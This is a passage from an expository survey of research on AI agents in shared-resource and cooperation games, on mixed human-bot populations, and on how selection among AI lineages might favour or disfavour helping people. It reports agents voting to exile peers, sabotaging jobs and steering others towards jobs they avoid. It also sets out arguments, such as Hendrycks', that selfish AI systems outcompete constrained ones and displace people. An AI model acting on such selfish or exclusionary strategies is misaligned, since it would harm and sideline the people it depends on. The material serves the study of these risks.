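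Piatti and colleagues also added a newcomer to their GovSim simulation after three months, instructed to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the catch became much less equal. In one of the better runs, the four original agents talked the newcomer into smaller catches. A person with different interests might get a similar reception, but the newcomer could fish on the same terms as the others and take part in every discussion, which a person might not be able to do. Piatti and colleagues describe adding humans as a promising next step.

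### Communities that can expel their members

GovSim's agents could only persuade one another, while those in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) could pass binding laws, including laws that expel a member.

Five agents again share a lake for 12 rounds, but each now needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that catches less must draw on its savings, and if they run out it leaves the game permanently, which Rehm treats as starvation. After fishing and talking, an agent may propose a law written as a short computer program. The software tests the law on a copy of the world and shows voters the results before they vote. If a majority approves, the law runs in every later round. Laws can cap catches, impose fines, move savings between members or exile a member.

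Rehm used three lakes. One keeps its full capacity of 100 units and can yield 50 a round, well above the 35 that five agents need. Another shrinks until supply over the whole game just equals need. The harshest shrinks to a capacity of 56, which yields 28 a round, exactly enough for four agents.

Eight language models played each version five times, with and without the power to make laws. Rehm measured how many groups reached the end without anyone starving.

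| | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful lake | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Lake with no slack | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Lake that can't feed five | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Self-government seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the improvement was 9 runs out of 40, and it was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for six such comparisons (p = 0.21). When fish were scarce, laws made hardly any difference.

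A group that exiled a member still counts as a success on this measure, as long as nobody starved, so equal success rates can hide differences in whether groups kept their members. In the harshest version, letting the agents reason at length before they proposed and voted raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs), and so did giving the group a starting treasury of 100 units. But all 11 successful groups in the reasoning condition had reduced their membership, while 10 of the 11 successful groups with a treasury kept all five agents and shared out the reserve.

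Without these changes, the agents often proposed exile but rarely approved it. Laws whose preview named someone for removal made up 16.9% of the 2,171 proposals across the three lakes, and only 1.6% of these passed. Many would also have removed more agents than necessary. On the harshest lake, 91 of the 118 such proposals would have removed two or more agents at once, although a healthy lake of that size feeds four. Rehm also let one agent enact laws alone, but this raised the success rate only to 15%, an increase that could be due to chance.

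To find out why exile failed, Rehm took a law from one of the games and varied when the removal would happen. The law got 8.3% of votes when the removal was immediate and the preview named the victim, and 54.7% when the removal would happen in a later round and the preview named nobody. Two thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they hadn't simply overlooked it. Adding a line that named the future victim cut approval to 32.6%. Nearly all of that drop came from agents who learned that they themselves would be removed. Their approval fell by 38.6 percentage points, compared with 5.5 points when the line named somebody else.

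In another experiment, the models cast 5,760 votes on a law that removed one named agent, and Rehm varied a short note attached to the ballot. On the harshest lake, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time without a note, 91% after a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% after one that told them to follow their own interest.

Across all three levels of scarcity, telling agents that a removed peer would not survive lowered approval of removal by only 10 points. A note that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning lowered it by 28. Agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots under every note, so these reports predicted their votes poorly.

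These experiments give little reason to think the models have a settled attitude towards exclusion. A sentence in the prompt or a delay in the law could change the result more than the harm itself did. A procedural rule protected members better than information about what would happen to them did, which is mildly encouraging for efforts to protect people through rules. But Rehm's agents were voting on one another, and results this sensitive to wording may not carry over to votes about people.

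### Agents that pay to think

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) simulates five language model agents that need energy to keep running, for up to 30 rounds. Generating text, including private reasoning, uses energy, and an agent shuts down when it runs out. In each round the agents recommend actions to one another, and then each attempts a job, donates energy or does nothing. The jobs are exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty. A wrong answer earns nothing, and agents who correctly answer the same question split the reward. An agent that has shut down can return only if another agent donates energy to it.

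The energy cost of a piece of text is

cost = 0.015 × number of tokens × √(model size)

where tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and size is in billions of parameters. For 1,000 tokens, a model of size 4 pays 30 units and a model of size 9 pays 45. The three smaller models had a size of 4, and the two larger ones had sizes of 8 and 9. All are tiny by current standards.

Hansen and colleagues ran the society five times with agents that had to maximise their own energy (the competitive version) and five times with agents that had to maximise the total energy of all agents (the cooperative version).

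| | Competitive | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Average rounds active, Gemma4-E4B (size 4) | 30.0 | 23.8 |
| Average rounds active, Qwen3-8B (size 8) | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Average rounds active, Qwen3.5-9B (size 9) | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| Share of Gemma4-E4B's actions that were donations | 0% | 29% |

Under competition, no agent donated, and both larger models shut down in every run. The size charge was only part of the reason, since the cost formula implies that the largest model also generated roughly 10,000 tokens a round, compared with a little over 4,000 for Gemma. When Hansen and colleagues removed the size charge, the larger models still spent the most, but every agent lasted all 30 rounds.

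Under the cooperative goal, the smaller agents repeatedly revived the larger ones, and some ran out of energy by doing so. The planner in the earlier illustration would have excluded members that used so much energy. The largest model earned only 0.36 units for each unit it used, so reviving it probably reduced the total that the agents were supposed to maximise. The agents may have overestimated what it could earn. Hansen and colleagues interpret the donations as an attempt to preserve the group's earning capacity. Donations stopped when no agent needed reviving, so the agents weren't sharing energy for the sake of equality.

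Competition produced little open hostility. In another version, agents could pay 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone who attempted it. Only one model did so, four times in total, though sabotage also meant giving up a turn's earnings. But competing agents more often recommended the same job to several others while planning to avoid it themselves. This could be strategic, since agents who share a job also share its reward.

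The society also survived when the number of jobs was halved, and the three small models still survived every competitive round. With only five runs per condition, small differences mean little, but the goal had a large effect on donations. Telling agents to count everybody's energy, meaning that of the five agents, was enough to make them support members who couldn't support themselves.

The Energy Society also has no customers for the agents' work. The jobs are exam questions that appear each day and automatically reward agents with energy, whether or not anyone has a use for the answers. In a real economy, much of that energy would have to come from customers, many of whom are people. The agents' apparent self-sufficiency depends on energy that the researchers provide.

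### People who fish in the same lake

In all three language-model simulations, only agents count as members. GovSim's efficiency score divides the agents' total catch by the most they could have caught sustainably. If people also depended on the lake, the score would not measure how they fared, as a small extension of the fishing game with made-up numbers illustrates.

Suppose a village takes 15 tons of fish a month and has no say in the agents' discussions. The agents have learned from GovSim to take exactly half the stock each month between them, which would be sustainable if nobody else were fishing. From a full lake of 100 tons, they take 50 and the village takes 15, leaving 35 to grow back to 70. The next month they take 35 and the village takes 15, and the remaining 20 tons grow to 40. After the third month only 5 tons are left, which double to 10, and in the fourth month the agents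 and the village take the last of the fish.

The agents could respond by keeping the villagers off the lake or by reducing their own catch to 35 tons.

| Over 12 months | Agents' catch | Villagers' catch | Lake at the end | Agents' efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents ignore the village | 110 tons | 50 tons | Empty | 18% |
| Agents keep the villagers out | 600 tons | 0 tons | Full | 100% |
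| Agents leave 15 tons a month | 420 tons | 180 tons | Full | 70% |

Keeping the villagers out gets a perfect score and sharing the lake gets 70%, although both preserve the fish equally well and the total catch is 600 tons either way. An agent trained to raise this score would have a reason to exclude people. Counting the villagers' catch in the score would remove that reason, but it would not give the agents a reason to let people fish, since 600 tons would get a perfect score however people and agents divided it.

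Better cooperation among the agents could help or harm the villagers. If five agents can't agree on a limit, they will ruin the lake for everyone, so people gain if the agents learn restraint. But agents who can coordinate can also better enforce a ban on outsiders. The simulations can't show which effect would be larger because they include no outsiders.

In Rehm's version, the agents could leave fish in the lake for others by capping their own catches, but they couldn't vote to pay anyone outside the group. The software rejects a law unless the changes in the treasury and the members' accounts add up to zero. Any payment to a villager would break that rule, so we can't tell from the absence of such payments whether the agents would have wanted to make them.

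If the agents caught and delivered those 15 tons, the villagers would merely be provided for. Even if the villagers do their own fishing, the agents set the amount and the villagers have no say.

A seat on the lake's council would give them one, though seats can lose their value. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three ways this can happen. People may lose their places in decision-making, AI systems may gain places and so change who can form a majority, or AI systems may control which options reach the people who decide. The first could mean removing three villagers from a council of five, and the second could mean adding six agents who vote together. In the third, all five villagers would keep their votes, but agents would draft the proposals.

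In Rehm's replay, approval for the same removal was 8% or 55% depending on when it took effect and what the ballot displayed, which gives some idea of how much drafting can matter. The voters were language models, but the human recruiters in Wilson and colleagues' experiment also changed their choices depending on what the software showed them.

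## Mixed groups of people and agents in cooperation games

The simulated societies described so far included no people. Models of hybrid populations include people, or at least simulated ones, and researchers mostly use them to study whether AI agents can help a population cooperate. This matters for human participation because people have little reason to stay in a shared project that others exploit. Researchers have also run cooperation games with real people, who don't always behave as the models assume.

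### People who copy and agents that don't

The simulated people copy players who do better, while the agents keep to a rule such as "always help" or "help only cooperators".

Many of these models use the Fermi rule for copying. A person compares payoffs with another player chosen at random, and adopts that player's behaviour with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

where β, the intensity of selection, measures how much payoffs matter. If the other player earned 0.4 more, the chance of copying is 51% when β is 0.1, 60% when it is 1, and 98% when it is 10. So people copy almost at random when β is low, and almost always follow whoever earns more when it is high.

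When people copy others at random, a single agent that never changes its behaviour can eventually lead everyone to adopt it, because people keep switching behaviours and the agent does not. If cooperation spreads this way, that is weak evidence that cooperating is beneficial, because an agent that always cheats could spread cheating in the same way.

### One round of a public goods game

In a public goods game, players decide whether to pay into a pool, which grows and is split equally among everyone. Say five people have a dollar each and the game triples whatever they pay in. If three of them contribute, the pool grows from $3 to $9 and everyone receives $1.80. The contributors gain 80 cents after subtracting the dollar they paid, and the other two gain $1.80.

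If one of those two had also contributed, they would have received $2.40 and gained $1.40, which is 40 cents less than they gained by keeping their dollar. Yet all five gain $2 each if everyone contributes, and nothing if nobody does. A contributor gets back only three fifths of each dollar they put in, so contributing loses them money unless the multiplier is at least 5, the size of the group.

In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) looked for rules for AI agents that would lower this threshold. They simulated 1,024 players in groups of five over 10,000 generations. Players who earned more left more descendants. They then replaced a chosen share of each player's four neighbours with agents.

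When the agents always contributed, everyone became richer, but players still got back the same fraction of each dollar they contributed, so the threshold stayed at 5. It also stayed at 5 when players could control the agents around them. Players made the agents contribute, since this cost them nothing, and kept their own money.

The threshold fell only when the agents copied the player. If a player has *k* neighbours and a share *ρ* of them are mimicking agents, a contribution brings in another *ρk* contributions. The player's return on a dollar rises to the multiplier times (1 + *ρk*)/(*k* + 1), so contributing pays when

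multiplier ≥ (*k* + 1) / (*ρk* + 1)

| Mimicking agents among a player's four neighbours | Lowest multiplier at which contributing pays |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| One | 2.5 |
| Two | 1.67 |
| Three | 1.25 |
| Four | 1 |

The simulations matched this formula. In the tripling game, one mimicking neighbour is enough, because a player who contributes a dollar then gets back $1.20.

Much of that gain comes from the player's share of the agents' contributions. The agents collect no payoffs and can't go broke, so nobody in the model has to earn the money they contribute. A company that ran such agents would have to pay for those contributions. The agents also observe and copy players perfectly, which Hintze and Adami acknowledge is unrealistic.

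### Agents that help everyone and agents that discriminate

In other models, however, agents with fixed rules can raise cooperation. One difference is that people in several of these models can copy the agents, whereas Hintze and Adami's players inherit their behaviour only from other players.

Many studies of mixed groups use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma*, compared "Samaritan" agents, which help everyone, with discriminating agents, which help only those they consider cooperative. Samaritans produced more cooperation when the intensity of selection was low, and discriminating agents produced more when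 it was high.

The copying rule suggests a reason. People who barely respond to payoffs are influenced mostly by how many examples of helping they see, and a Samaritan always sets one. A Samaritan does little good when people respond strongly to payoffs, because it rewards defectors as much as cooperators. But copying the agents can't be the whole explanation, since Zimmaro and colleagues found more cooperation when people who could recognise agents ignored the agents' payoffs.

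The effect of adding more agents also varies. In the model in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (Si, He and colleagues, 2024), two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 1 + *d*, and the cooperator loses *d*. Si and colleagues varied *d* from 0 to 0.2 and added bots that cooperated 90% of the time, up to half of the population.

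In a population of 500 where anyone could meet anyone, the bots increased cooperation among people as long as β was below about 100. Above that, people followed payoffs so closely that they defected anyway. On a grid of 100,000 players with eight neighbours each, people sustained some cooperation without bots when *d* was below 0.13, because cooperators formed clusters and supported one another. Adding bots reduced that cooperation when β was 10, perhaps because the bots also helped neighbouring defectors. When *d* was above 0.13, the bots increased cooperation slightly, but people cooperated less than 10% of the time even when half of the players were bots.

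The bots did this damage whether people had to choose between full cooperation and none or could cooperate partially. But when each person had a probability of cooperating and drew a new action from it each time, the same bots increased cooperation on the grid. Whether the bots helped or harmed therefore depended on how the model turned people's inclinations into actions.

More cooperation doesn't always make people better off. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024) reports that bots acting as third parties can increase cooperation, but too many of them reduce what the population earns.

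### Reputation and fairness

People often help those with a good reputation, which works badly when they disagree about who deserves one. For example, Ann refuses to help Bob because she thinks he is a cheat. Carl thinks well of Bob, so he concludes that Ann is the cheat and refuses to help her. Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated 100 people with private opinions of each other. Helping lowered the giver's payoff by 1 and, in their main example, raised the receiver's by 3. Without an artificial agent, nearly everyone ended up refusing to help.

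They then let people meet an artificial agent in a fixed share of encounters, τ. An agent that helped only people it considered good increased cooperation, but the τ required depended on how people judged one another. A low τ was enough if people approved of anyone who helped, or condemned only those who refused to help a good person. If they also condemned people for helping someone with a bad reputation, τ had to be higher, and once it was high enough, cooperation abruptly became almost universal.

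An agent that helped everyone reduced cooperation under both of the more lenient standards. In a simplified calculation where no person discriminates and the agent never makes mistakes, someone who always helps gives up 1 per round but receives 3τ from a discriminating agent, which someone who never helps doesn't get. Helping therefore leaves a person better off once τ exceeds one third. An unconditional agent gives both people the same 3τ, so it adds no reason to help.

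In the cooperative populations, many of the simulated people helped everyone and left punishing defectors to the agent, which Pires and Santos compare to delegation. These people still helped, but they had given up a decision that used to affect who received help, so one part of their participation shrank as cooperation grew.

Agents can also change what people regard as an acceptable deal. In the bargaining model by Song and colleagues, proposers offer either half or a tenth of a sum of money, and both sides get nothing if the receiver refuses. An agent that refuses low offers has far more influence than one that makes fair offers. When the intensity β was 0.1, one strict receiver was enough to make both human groups fair. When β was 100, it took about 58 strict receivers alongside 100 human receivers. Generous proposers had no effect on their own at that intensity, but they could replace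 some of the strict receivers. A mix of 38 generous proposers and 20 strict receivers had the same effect as 58 strict receivers.

The threshold of 58 agents describes where the population spends most of its time in the very long run, as rare random changes move it between states. If 58 agents refuse low offers and all the human receivers accept them, a low offer still earns more on average than a fair one (0.57 compared with 0.5). A negotiator therefore can't conclude much from the threshold about whether offers will become fairer this year.

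Song and colleagues needed fewer agents to spread fairness when the agents could predict the lowest offer each person would accept. These agents offered half of the sum to people who would refuse anything less and a tenth to everyone else. Fairness spread because people who would accept low offers received less.

### When people know that their partner is a machine

Simulated people in these models mostly respond to payoffs, but real people may also care who or what they are playing with. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review of the field, reports that a few cooperative bots can increase cooperation if people don't know they are playing with bots, especially if the bots interact with many different people. People tend to wait for someone else to cooperate first,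 but they also become more likely to exploit others once they see many cooperators.

According to the same review, groups with identifiable bots did no better than all-human groups. An exception was one openly identified bot that suggested people form links with cooperators and exclude defectors. It made the group more cooperative partly by influencing who could take part.

People may also take advantage of a machine because they trust it to behave well. For *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) ran prisoner's dilemma experiments at Universitat Jaume I in Spain. In single-round games, participants were as likely to cooperate with an artificial agent as with a person. In repeated games, they cooperated less with the agent and more often defected while expecting it to cooperate. They did this even though the agent was playing on behalf of another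 person.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested agents with different personalities in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*. Their 1,152 participants exchanged messages with a partner before each single-round prisoner's dilemma, and knew whether that partner was a person or an AI. The table uses standard deviations to show the difference from games between two people, so 0.5 means the average shifted by half the typical spread between participants.

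| AI partner | Human cooperation compared with a human partner |
|---|---|
| Fair, but slightly favouring its own interests | 0.11 lower, not statistically significant |
| Always cooperative | 0.52 lower |
| Selfish | 0.97 lower |

The always-cooperative agents got less cooperation than the fair ones, which sometimes broke their promises. Participants who played with the cooperative agents were split over whether other people would reciprocate cooperation or exploit it. This resembles Pires and Santos's finding that unconditional help can weaken cooperation, although Wang and colleagues' agents were strangers in every round and couldn't punish anyone later. The fair agents differed from the cooperative ones in their messages as well as their choices, so the experiment doesn't show that breaking promises made them effective.

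An accommodating machine can be a good partner when a game is repeated. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In each round, two cooperators earned 30 points each and two defectors earned 17 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Players who always cooperated with each other could therefore expect 150 points each. A player who defected from the start could expect 37 + (4 × 17), or 105, if the partner responded by defecting in every later round.

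| Partner | Communication | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 49% |
| AI | Chat before each game | 84% |
| AI | Chat before every round | 85% |

When participants had a human partner and chatted before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points less than with the AI. The gap was borderline significant overall and indistinguishable from zero in the last three of the seven games. Anwar and Georgalos thus found no machine penalty when people could talk, but they didn't have people play one another without chat, so their experiment can't show whether talking removed one.

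People can cooperate equally often with a person and with an AI while using different strategies. With chat before every round, the most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. It accounted for 40% of participants. Against the AI, 40% cooperated unconditionally and nobody appeared to use tit-for-tat, though the data can't fully distinguish the two strategies because defection was rare. When cooperation with the AI broke down, the person had almost always defected first.

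A machine's effect may be weaker still in a group. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put people in groups of three, added a bot as the fourth player, and told them it was either an AI or a human. The final sample had 236 people. In each of ten rounds, players had 100 tokens and could contribute any number to a pool, which grew by half before the group shared it equally.

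Contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40. They were an estimated 1.09 tokens higher under the human label, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.738). Mutzner and colleagues conclude that a true difference of more than about 4 tokens is unlikely. People contributed more if the others had contributed more in the previous round. The researchers infer that the group's behaviour, rather than the identity of its members, drives cooperation.

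The bot's behaviour didn't make a significant difference either. Some bots always contributed all 100 tokens, others matched the group's previous average, and others contributed nothing. Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the bot had done. The experiment shows that one unobtrusive machine doesn't spoil cooperation among three people. It is weaker evidence about groups where people can see a machine exploiting them or where machines are the majority. Mutzner and colleagues note that Makovi and colleagues did find a penalty when participants believed that all their partners were machines.

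The results for pairs are mixed too. Mutzner and colleagues cite *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi et al., 2025), a prisoner's dilemma experiment with 402 participants, as another case with no significant difference between human and AI partners. Together, the experiments suggest that the penalty depends on whether people can talk, how the agent behaves, and how many other people are present, so a modeller couldn't subtract the same amount from every encounter.

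### Letting an agent play

People can also take part through an agent. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, studied a game in which six players start with 40 units of money each and must together contribute 120 over ten rounds. If they reach the target, they keep what they have left. If they fail, they have a 90% chance of losing it all. A player who contributes a fair share of 20 in a successful group keeps 20, while one who contributes nothing in a group that fails keeps 4 on average.

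| Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 66.7% |
| Six agents that participants chose from a list | 15 | 87% |
| Six agents that participants configured themselves | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

Participants who delegated made their choice before the game and couldn't change it. This may have helped, because an agent doesn't stop contributing when its owner gets angry or tempted. But 20 of 23 groups of agents succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 groups of people, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

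*Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, also reports that most people who had delegated would have preferred to play the next game themselves. Participants in the hybrid groups also underestimated the agents' contributions. In groups that failed, 80% of the 15 people thought the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. In successful groups, the agents had contributed 8.48% more than the people, but almost half of the 33 participants still thought the humans had contributed more.

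A larger experiment found that delegation could make groups less successful. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (2025), Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues had 460 people play in 115 groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% risk of loss. Each group played twice, and participants who used agents could reprogram them before the second game.

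When players could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units a round, groups of agents contributed more than groups of people, but the two were about equally likely to reach the target of 80. In the first game, groups of agents contributed an average of 91.78. When players could also contribute 1 or 3, 91% of the groups of people reached the target in both games, and groups of agents did significantly worse (p = 0.001). People could adjust their contributions as the total approached 80, while an agent could only follow instructions that its owner had written without knowing what the others would do. Group members also ended up with more unequal amounts of money when they delegated to agents.

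Other players may respond badly to delegation if they know about it. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew an AI was deciding for their partner. When they weren't sure, they behaved normally and often secretly used the AI themselves.

Owners in the collective-risk games still participated in a limited sense. They held the money and set a policy that affected the result, but they made one decision, while other participants made ten.

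### Who decides how many people take part

Almost all of this research has the same limitation as Song and colleagues' model, because the researchers set how many people take part or what share of players the agents replace.

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hintze and Adami | 1,024 players | 0% to 100% of each player's neighbours |
| Si and colleagues | At least half of the population | Up to half of the population |
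| Pires and Santos | 100 | One, in a chosen share of encounters |
| Song and colleagues | 100 proposers and 100 receivers | A chosen number on either side |
| Mutzner and colleagues | Three per group | One per group |
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues, hybrid groups | Three per group | Three per group |

Hintze and Adami explain that they set the share of agents because nobody knows how far AI will replace human decision-makers. This is a sensible way to study cooperation, but it means that human participation can't be one of the findings. In their model, agents never replace the player at the centre of a group. Even when agents fill all four neighbouring places, which is when contributing most easily becomes advantageous, 1,024 people remain in the population.

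The copying rule has the same gap, because a simulated person who copies a successful agent adopts its behaviour and remains a person. But a firm may copy a rival that uses a purchasing agent by buying one and dismissing its human buyer. If copying an agent meant being replaced by one, the Fermi rule would describe displacement. With β at 10 and an agent earning 0.4 more than a person, the person would have a 98% chance of being replaced at each comparison.

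Places in the experiments were also fixed, so nobody could dismiss a participant and use an agent instead. The closest evidence on replacement comes from asking participants whether they would delegate again, and their answers suggest that many people want to keep playing. At work, though, an employer often makes that choice.

A defender of these models can reply that cooperation affects whether participation pays. In the tripling game, each player gains $2 if everyone contributes and nothing if nobody does. Someone who could earn $1.50 elsewhere would stay in a group where everyone contributes and leave one where nobody does. An agent that brings about cooperation could therefore keep people in a system they would otherwise leave.

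The reply works when people decide for themselves, but it can fail when someone else owns the places. Han and colleagues point out that models usually treat agents as independent, although companies may own many of them. Suppose a firm owns all five places and pays $1.50 a round for each person or 50 cents for each agent. If everyone contributes, the group gains $10, of which the firm keeps $2.50 with five people and $7.50 with five agents. The firm therefore has a reason to replace the people even though everyone cooperates in both cases.

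If the agents mimic people, contributing only when a person does, the firm earns the most by keeping one person and replacing the other four. Five agents would have nobody to copy, so the firm would lose the $2.50 it spends on running them. With one person and four agents, it makes $6.50, and each further person reduces that by $1. The remaining person's decision determines whether the group produces anything. But the firm would make another dollar by switching to agents that always contribute, so it would keep that person only as long as someone enforced the requirement to mimic.

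A model could show that cooperation keeps people involved only if it let the number of people vary, as some models of AI independence do. It would also need to specify what people could earn elsewhere, what agents cost to run, and who decides whether a person or an agent fills each place. Researchers could then run the model several times, changing only the agents' rules, and count how many people remain and how many decisions they still make. If the rules that produced more cooperation also kept more people, the results would support the claim that cooperation keeps people involved.

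Such a model would also need realistic human behaviour, including the tendency to exploit a cooperative machine. In Anwar and Georgalos's game, a person who defects against a cooperating agent gains 7 extra points, while the agent loses 30. Where places are fixed, the agent cannot switch partners. If agents could choose between human and AI partners, they might soon refuse to play with people who exploited them.

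## When selection among AI systems favours helping people

In most of the cooperation models, people adapted while the agents followed rules the researchers had fixed. Real AI systems change too, because companies copy the ones that do well, abandon others, and build successors from what worked. If helping people makes a system more likely to spread, people could keep some influence over AI systems even if nobody gave them a goal about people. If helping only uses up a system's resources, helpful systems could disappear.

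### Kind machines and selfish machines

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to the New Zealand newspaper The Press, Samuel Butler hoped that machines would be kind to the people they depended on. He expected machines to become the superior race while people went on feeding and repairing them and building new ones. He thought machines could stop depending on people if they ever learned to reproduce by themselves, and he ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed.

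More than a century later, Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, predicted a similar course for self-reproducing software and robots. At first, people would redesign these systems to benefit both people and the systems, as engineers redesign cars. Later the systems might modify their own designs and become more capable than people, which could lead them to compete with people. Farmer and Belin didn't argue that the systems would have to be selfish. They feared hostile successors if people built them for war, and hoped for enlightened ones if people built them for productive work.

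Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made a more pessimistic case. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will tend to earn more money. Competitors copy it, and after many rounds of copying most agents have weak constraints. Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if its behaviour spreads its own design at the expense of others, whatever it intends, so a program that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense.

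Hendrycks also considered whether the mechanisms that sustain altruism in nature would protect people, and concluded that they mostly would not. Animals help partners who can return the favour, but people may eventually have little to offer a far more capable AI. Animals also help their relatives, but people are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Groups whose members help one another can outcompete other groups, but a group of AI systems would benefit from including people only if they contributed something.

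*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same kind of reasoning. Animals evolved a desire for dominance because it helped them survive and reproduce. People select AI systems for usefulness, which favours submissive systems that flatter their users over systems that try to control them.

Both arguments assume that some traits lead to more copies of an AI system, but they disagree about which traits. An AI system can also please a customer without helping people in general. For example, a purchasing agent may serve its owner perfectly while ruining a river that thousands of people use.

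### How model families copy, vary and compete

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks takes these three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, and none of them requires DNA or a wish to reproduce.

AI models vary because developers train them differently and adapt them to different jobs. They resemble their predecessors because developers start from an existing model, or at least reuse its design and training data. They spread at different rates because customers and investors prefer some to others. When a model attracts more revenue, its developer can buy more computing power and run more copies of it.

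*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied inheritance in 1.86 million AI models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. The study built family trees by linking each adapted model to the one it came from. Models in the same family had more traits in common than models from different families. Some traits also changed in a consistent direction from parent to child. Models that supported many languages tended to produce descendants that supported only English, and licences shifted from restrictive commercial ones to more permissive ones.

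This is good evidence for variation and inheritance, but weaker evidence for selection. A trait can drift because developers keep altering it in the same way, even if models with that trait don't leave more descendants. Laufer and colleagues measured traits using the models' labels and documentation, so the study doesn't show whether a tendency to help people is inherited or affects how widely a model spreads.

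### An instance that helps and one that doesn't

Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model of when selection would favour helping. Each individual in it is an AI instance, defined as a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances that share a heritable policy form a lineage, such as a family of models from one developer. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year.

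In each cycle, an instance is either self-directed or aligned. A self-directed instance puts everything it earns into making more instances. An aligned instance spends a fraction *c* of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health. "Aligned" describes only what the instance does, so an instance with no concern for people counts as aligned if it provides the service. The lineage's policy is its aligned share *f*, the fraction of its instances that help.

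Most cycles are normal, but with probability *p* a failure hits the whole lineage at once. Instances that share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data centres or power supplies can fail together. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents simultaneously on one mathematical problem in September 2026. After a failure, an instance continues only if someone or something restores it.

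People restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* is their targeting accuracy. It is 1 if they never make a mistake and one half if they ignore how the instance behaved. Each instance they restore leaves *H* successors, where *H* is the human restoration capacity. The lineage can also restore instances without human help, adding *A* successors per instance, whether or not the instance helped. In normal cycles, a self-directed instance leaves *m* successors, and people may add a reward worth a fraction *B* of that.

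| Average successors of one instance | After a shared failure | In a normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | *sH* + *A* | *m*(1 − *c* + *sB*) |
| Self-directed | (1 − *s*)*H* + *A* | *m*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*) |

For example, suppose that *m* is 1.5, *c* is 0.10, *s* is 0.95 and *H* is 1, with no rewards and no autonomous restoration. An aligned instance then leaves 1.35 successors in a normal cycle and 0.95 after a failure, while a self-directed one leaves 1.5 and 0.05. Helping therefore works like insurance, because it reduces an instance's successors by a tenth in every normal cycle but leaves many more of them after a failure.

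### Why average growth is the wrong measure

If failures occur in 2% of cycles, this insurance slightly lowers the average number of successors per instance, from 1.47 in a lineage that never helps to 1.45 in one where 15% of instances help. But a lineage's size after many cycles is its starting size multiplied by the growth factor from each cycle, so one very small factor can undo a long run of good cycles.

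Consider 100 cycles that include two failures. Their order makes no difference.

| Instances that help | Growth factor in a normal cycle | Growth factor after a failure | Final size, if the lineage that never helps ends at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 15% | 1.48 | 0.185 | 3.1 |
| All | 1.35 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The lineage in which 15% of instances help ends up three times as large as the one that never helps. The lineage in which every instance helps loses almost nothing in either failure, but helping slows its growth so much that it ends up at a hundredth of the size.

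Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Over many cycles, the average of that sum settles at the expected logarithm of the growth factor:

long-run growth = *p* × log(growth factor after a failure) + (1 − *p*) × log(growth factor in a normal cycle)

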